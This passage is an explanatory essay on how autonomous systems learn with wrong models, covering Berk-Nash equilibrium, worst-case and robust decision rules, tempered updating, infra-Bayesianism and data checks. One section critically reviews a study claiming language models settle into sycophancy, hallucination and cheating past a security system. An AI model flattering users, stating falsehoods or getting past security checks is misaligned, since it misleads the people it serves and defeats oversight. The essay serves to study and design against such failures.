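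Berk also gives an example in which the posterior never settles. The same can happen here if the true rate is almost exactly 4.02%, where the two candidates fit equally well. The odds then swing back and forth indefinitely, and the system alternates between long periods of confident action and equally confident restraint.

A cruder model, in which both candidates gave occupied vehicles a probability of zero, would have failed visibly, because the first occupied vehicle would have made the system divide by zero. With probabilities of 0.1% and 20%, no observation is impossible, so the calculation always produces an answer.

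### When actions decide what the system observes

In that example, the system found out about every vehicle, whatever it did. In practice, a system's actions often affect what it observes. Esponda and Pouzo (2014), in *Berk-Nash Equilibrium*, extend Berk's result to such cases. A way of behaving and a belief form a Berk-Nash equilibrium if they support each other:

1. The behaviour is the best choice given the belief.
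2. The belief includes only the candidates nearest to the truth, with the divergence for each action weighted by how often the system takes that action.

*Misspecified learning and evolutionary stability* (2025) describes the agents in this theory as using data to pick the best-fitting link between actions and outcomes from a set of links that are all wrong.

Suppose a system considers every occupancy rate from 0 to 100%, including 2%. When it holds back from a vehicle, it later learns reliably whether anyone was inside. When it acts, it detects only one in 20 of the occupied vehicles, much as the Cruise robotaxi's sensors could not detect the woman under the car. The system assumes that its records are equally reliable whether it acts or holds back.

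If the system always acts, it records 2% × 1/20 = 0.1% of vehicles as occupied. The best-fitting rate is then 0.1%, and at that rate acting is the best choice. If it always holds, it records 2% as occupied, and at that rate holding is the best choice. Both are Berk-Nash equilibria, and which one the system reaches depends on its initial beliefs.

Better data wouldn't necessarily help. If the system held back at random 40% of the time, its combined records would show a rate of 0.4 × 2% + 0.6 × 0.1% = 0.86%, which is still below the limit, so it would act the other 60% of the time. Adding more rates to its list wouldn't help either, because the list already contains the right one and the system never considers that acting hides the evidence of harm.

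Esponda and Pouzo take their examples from economics and psychology. In one, an instructor praises or criticises students whose performance varies at random. Students who have just done badly usually do better next time, and students who have just done well usually do worse, whatever the instructor says. An instructor who doesn't allow for this concludes that criticism helps and praise harms, and so criticises too much. If the instructor loses almost nothing by giving undeserved criticism, he or she criticises nearly everyone.

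A system may also never settle on one action. For example, a shop can charge 2 or 10 for a product, and sells 34 units at the lower price and 2 at the higher one, so it earns 68 at the lower price and only 20 at the higher one. But the shop's model underestimates how steeply sales fall as the price rises. After charging 2 for a long time, the shop expects to sell 10 units at a price of 10, so it raises the price. After charging 10 for a long time, it correctly expects to earn more at 2, so it lowers the price again. In the only equilibrium, the shop charges the higher price one time in 36.

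Some wrong models do no harm. A worker whose tax rate rises with income may wrongly believe that every extra unit of income is taxed at the same rate. In one version of this example, the best-fitting single rate is correct on average near the worker's own income, so the worker chooses the right amount of work. A worker who instead mistakes the average tax rate for the rate on extra income works too much.

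Esponda and Pouzo prove that the finite games they study always have at least one equilibrium, and that if behaviour settles down, it settles at an equilibrium, but they don't prove that it will settle down. Their agents consider only the immediate payoff and believe that the environment is stable. An autonomous system that plans ahead or faces an adapting enemy doesn't fit these assumptions, so the theory can help identify what could go wrong with such a system but can't predict what will happen.

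### Whether this explains the behaviour of language models

In *Epistemic Traps*, Xu, Qu and colleagues (2026) apply a more general version of this theory to language models. They argue that sycophancy (agreeing with users who are wrong), hallucination (confidently stating falsehoods) and deception are stable consequences of a misspecified model, not temporary training errors.

Their proof about sycophancy concerns an agent with two actions. It can agree with a mistaken user or correct the user, and it then either gets approval or doesn't. The agent wrongly assumes that the chances of approval for the two actions add up to 100%. If agreeing earns approval with probability θ, correcting must earn it with probability 1 − θ. When the agent agrees a share s of the time, the best-fitting value is

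θ = s × (approval rate for agreeing) + (1 − s) × (1 − approval rate for correcting)

The agent prefers to agree if θ is above 50%. The table applies the formula to three sets of true approval rates.

| True approval for agreeing | True approval for correcting | θ if it always agrees | θ if it always corrects | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 70% | 30% | 30% | Learns to correct |
| 70% | 90% | 70% | 10% | Keeps doing whichever it started with |
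| 30% | 40% | 30% | 60% | Switches back and forth |

An agent with a correct model would correct the user in all three cases, because correcting earns more approval. The misspecified agent learns this reliably only in the first row. In the second, an agent that always agrees with the user believes that correcting them would earn approval 30% of the time, but the true figure is 90%.

The proof is valid for such an agent, but it doesn't show that any language model makes the same assumption. The 50% boundary exists only because the agent requires the two chances to add up to 100%. The section on hallucination renames the two actions and reuses the proof, so it adds no independent support.

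Xu and colleagues then tested six language models, including GPT-5 Nano and DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, without retraining them. Each model chose 50 times in a row whether to agree with the user or correct them, and its prompt listed its last ten choices and their scores. The results broadly followed the pattern in the table. The models almost always corrected the user when correcting scored well and agreeing scored badly. They varied a lot from run to run when both scored well, and switched between the two most often when both scored badly.

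A simpler explanation also fits these results. An agent that repeats an action after a success and switches after a failure would also get stuck on one action when both usually succeed, and would alternate when both usually fail. And after ten choices of the same action, the prompt no longer contains any evidence about the other one, so even an agent with a correct model might not know whether the other was better. Xu and colleagues conclude that their results rule out the standard theory, in which the agent has a correct model. But in their version of that theory, the agent knows the true approval rates from the start, so it has nothing to learn. The tests therefore can't show whether an agent has a misspecified model or simply lacks information.

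The proof about deception is close to Berk's example. An agent can report honestly for a guaranteed 10 points, or try to get past a security system, gaining 100 points if it succeeds and losing 100 if it gets caught. Cheating is worthwhile only if the chance of getting caught is below 45%. Suppose the agent can't consider a chance above 10%. Even if it gets caught every time, it settles on 10%, the nearest value it can consider. It therefore keeps cheating, expecting an average of 80 points and losing 100 each time.

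In the matching experiment, the researchers supplied the restricted beliefs themselves. They told the "overconfident" agent that the risk was below 10% and added, "you rarely update this belief, even after failures". The models kept cheating nearly every time, even when detection was certain. This mostly shows that they followed instructions. It remains untested whether ordinary training gives language models beliefs that resist evidence in this way.

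Xu and colleagues recommend designing a system so that it can't hold the beliefs that would justify harmful actions. One of their suggestions is a separate risk-assessment module that can't output a probability of failure below a fixed minimum. In the experiment, agents told that the risk was above 90% almost never cheated, even when the real risk was zero. That is a good result when the action is cheating, but a car or an air-defence battery with a similar minimum would fail to take many safe and useful actions.

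A minimum also works only if the system acts on it, and the Claude models did not act on their own estimates of the risk.

### Preparing for the worst case

A fixed minimum for the risk is a simple kind of worst-case rule, which picks the action with the best result under the least favourable candidate. In the vehicle example, the least favourable candidate for acting is 20%. At that rate, acting yields an average of 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 100 = −19.2, while holding yields 0, so the system always holds. If the true rate is 2%, holding is right and avoids an average loss of 1.02 per vehicle. If the true rate is 0.1%, holding needlessly gives up an average gain of 0.90 per vehicle. More data won't change the system's choice, because the rule doesn't depend on how probable the 20% candidate is.

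For tasks with several steps, engineers often describe the problem as a Markov decision process. This lists the possible states of the world, the actions available in each state, the immediate reward R for each action, and the probability P of each state that could follow. The value V of a state is the best average total the system can still earn from there. It satisfies the Bellman equation:

V(s) = max over actions a of [ R(s, a) + γ × sum over next states s′ of P(s′ | s, a) × V(s′) ]

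The number γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. A robust Markov decision process replaces the single P with a set U of possible ones and assumes the worst of them:

V(s) = max over a of min over P in U of [ R(s, a) + γ × sum over s′ of P(s′ | s, a) × V(s′) ]

The extra step makes a difference if the system can look before it acts. Suppose that somebody can inspect a vehicle at a cost of 0.5 and always finds out whether it is occupied. After the inspection, an empty vehicle has a value of 1, because the system will act on it, and an occupied one has a value of 0. With γ set to 1, the worst-case value of inspecting is

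−0.5 + 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.3

This is better than holding, so under the worst-case rule the system now inspects every vehicle and acts on the empty ones. The rule excludes every useful action only if each one could turn out very badly. The next table compares average results per vehicle.

| Rule | True rate 0.1% | True rate 2% |
|---|---|---|
| Bayes' rule with 0.1% and 20%, after learning | +0.90 | −1.02 |
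| Worst case of 0.1% and 20% | 0 | 0 |
| Worst case of 0.1% and 20%, with inspections at 0.5 | +0.50 | +0.48 |
| Worst case of 0.1% and 0.5% | +0.90 | −1.02 |

The last row shows what happens when the set is too narrow. At 0.5%, the worst case the system considers, acting still gains 0.995 − 0.5 = 0.495 on average, so it acts on every vehicle. Where the true rate is 2%, it does exactly as much harm as the system that did not prepare for a worst case.

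The set of 0.1% and 20% leaves out the true rate too, and holding was right only because 20% happens to be worse than 2%. When the danger can be expressed as a single number, designers can arrange this by including a very high value, but it is much harder when they haven't thought of the danger. Suppose the drone boat's software had prepared for the worst combination of wind, current and movement by other boats. It would probably have tried to get away from the towboat sooner and faster, which would have made the accident worse because a rope connected the two boats.

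The usual form of the robust equation allows a different worst case for each state and action. A computer can then solve the equation by applying it repeatedly, but the result can be more pessimistic than any single candidate would justify. Requiring the same candidate to apply to every state and action is more realistic but can make the problem far harder to solve.

### Building the set from data

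For each possible action, distributionally robust optimisation finds the worst average result across all probability distributions within a chosen distance of the past data. It then picks the action for which that result is best.

Suppose 1 of the 1,000 vehicles in the data was occupied. The designers might have the system consider every rate within a certain Kullback-Leibler divergence of the observed one. If they use a standard approximation to choose that distance, so that the set should contain the true rate about 95% of the time, the set extends up to about 0.44%. Acting is still worthwhile at that rate, so the system acts. Considering the whole set protects the system against an unlucky sample from the place where the data came from, but not against a rate of 2% somewhere else.

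The designers would have to make the distance about eight times as large to include 2%. The 1,000 observations would give them no reason to do so, and the larger distance would make the system hold back even where 0.1% was correct. More data from the same place would make the problem worse, because the usual distance shrinks as the sample grows.

Some versions of the method also measure distance in a way that excludes any outcome missing from the data. If no drone boat in the records had a rope attached, allowing a larger distance would not add that possibility to the set. Other measures can include new outcomes, but only if the software can represent them.

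### Learning more slowly

Tempered Bayesian updating makes each piece of evidence count for less. The system raises the strength of the evidence to a power η between 0 and 1:

new odds = old odds × (strength of the evidence)^η

With η = 0.1, the 100 vehicles that produced odds of 71,000 to 1 produce odds of only about 3 to 1. The system still gives the 20% candidate a probability of about a quarter, so its average estimate is about 5% and it correctly holds back.

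But after 1,000 vehicles with the same share occupied, the odds reach 71,000 to 1 again. With only these two candidates, a fixed η means the system needs ten times as much data to reach the same wrong conclusion. The delay may be useful if somebody uses it to find the missing candidate, but the system also learns more slowly when one of its candidates is right. Fisac's drone limits overconfidence differently, by gradually giving old evidence less weight.

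### Describing only part of the world

Infra-Bayesianism, a theory Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel developed for AI agents, addresses the problem that the real world is too complicated for any agent to describe in full. An ordinary Bayesian hypothesis has to give a probability to everything the agent might observe, but an infra-Bayesian one can make a claim about part of the world, such as "each vehicle has at most a 5% chance of being occupied, whatever happened before", and leave the rest open.

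Mathematically, the hypothesis is the set of all probability distributions that fit this statement. The agent chooses the plan whose worst average result across these distributions is best. If the chance is really 2% by day and 4% at night, the statement is still true, even though the agent has never considered a difference between day and night.

If such a set is updated without care, the choice that looks best after a new observation can conflict with the plan that looked best beforehand. The theory prevents this by attaching to each distribution a weight for how probable that distribution made the observation and a record of what the agent would have earned if it had observed something else. The agent uses both when it looks for the worst case.

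The theory makes it easier for the truth to be among the possibilities, but it also makes the agent more cautious. At a 5% chance, acting yields 0.95 − 5 = −4.05 on average, so the agent holds. The statement that the chance is at most 0.5% would let it act, but that statement is false in the example. If every statement the agent considers is false, it loses its protection, as with any other worst-case rule. Calculating with such large sets is also difficult, and the work so far is mainly mathematics, not software for real machines.

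### Checking the model against the data

None of these methods can show that all of a system's candidates are wrong, but comparing each candidate directly with the data can. Bayes' rule only compares the candidates with each other. After 100 vehicles with two occupied, it favoured a rate of 0.1% over 20% by 71,000 to 1, leaving the system almost certain of 0.1%. Yet both rates fit the data badly. If the rate were 0.1%, a sample of 100 would contain two or more occupied vehicles only about 0.5% of the time. If it were 20%, a sample of 100 would contain two or fewer only about once in 15 million tries.

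The designers could therefore make the system stop and call for help when it finds two or more occupied vehicles in a batch of 100. At a true rate of 2%, each batch has about a 60% chance of triggering the alarm, so the system would usually stop within two batches. At a true rate of 0.1%, it would stop needlessly about once in 22,000 vehicles. After a stop, people could look for a rate that fits the data better and add it to the system's list. If they added 2%, the system could compare it with 0.1% and find that two occupied vehicles in 100 are about 61 times as likely at the higher rate.

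The check has to come early, because a system that acts while gathering the data may harm the people in the first two occupied vehicles before the alarm goes off. The system can instead wait to act until it has gathered the data, though this causes some delay.

A check can find only errors that affect the records. If the system acts and then overlooks 19 out of 20 occupied vehicles, its records match a rate of 0.1%, so it passes the check. Finding the error requires evidence from another source, such as people who inspect the vehicles afterwards.

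The drone boat's rule assumed that moving away from the towboat would increase the distance between them. A simpler check would have been to compare the expected distance with the measured one. This could have revealed within seconds that something was wrong, without the software having to model the rope. Switching off the engine would then probably have been safer than pulling harder.
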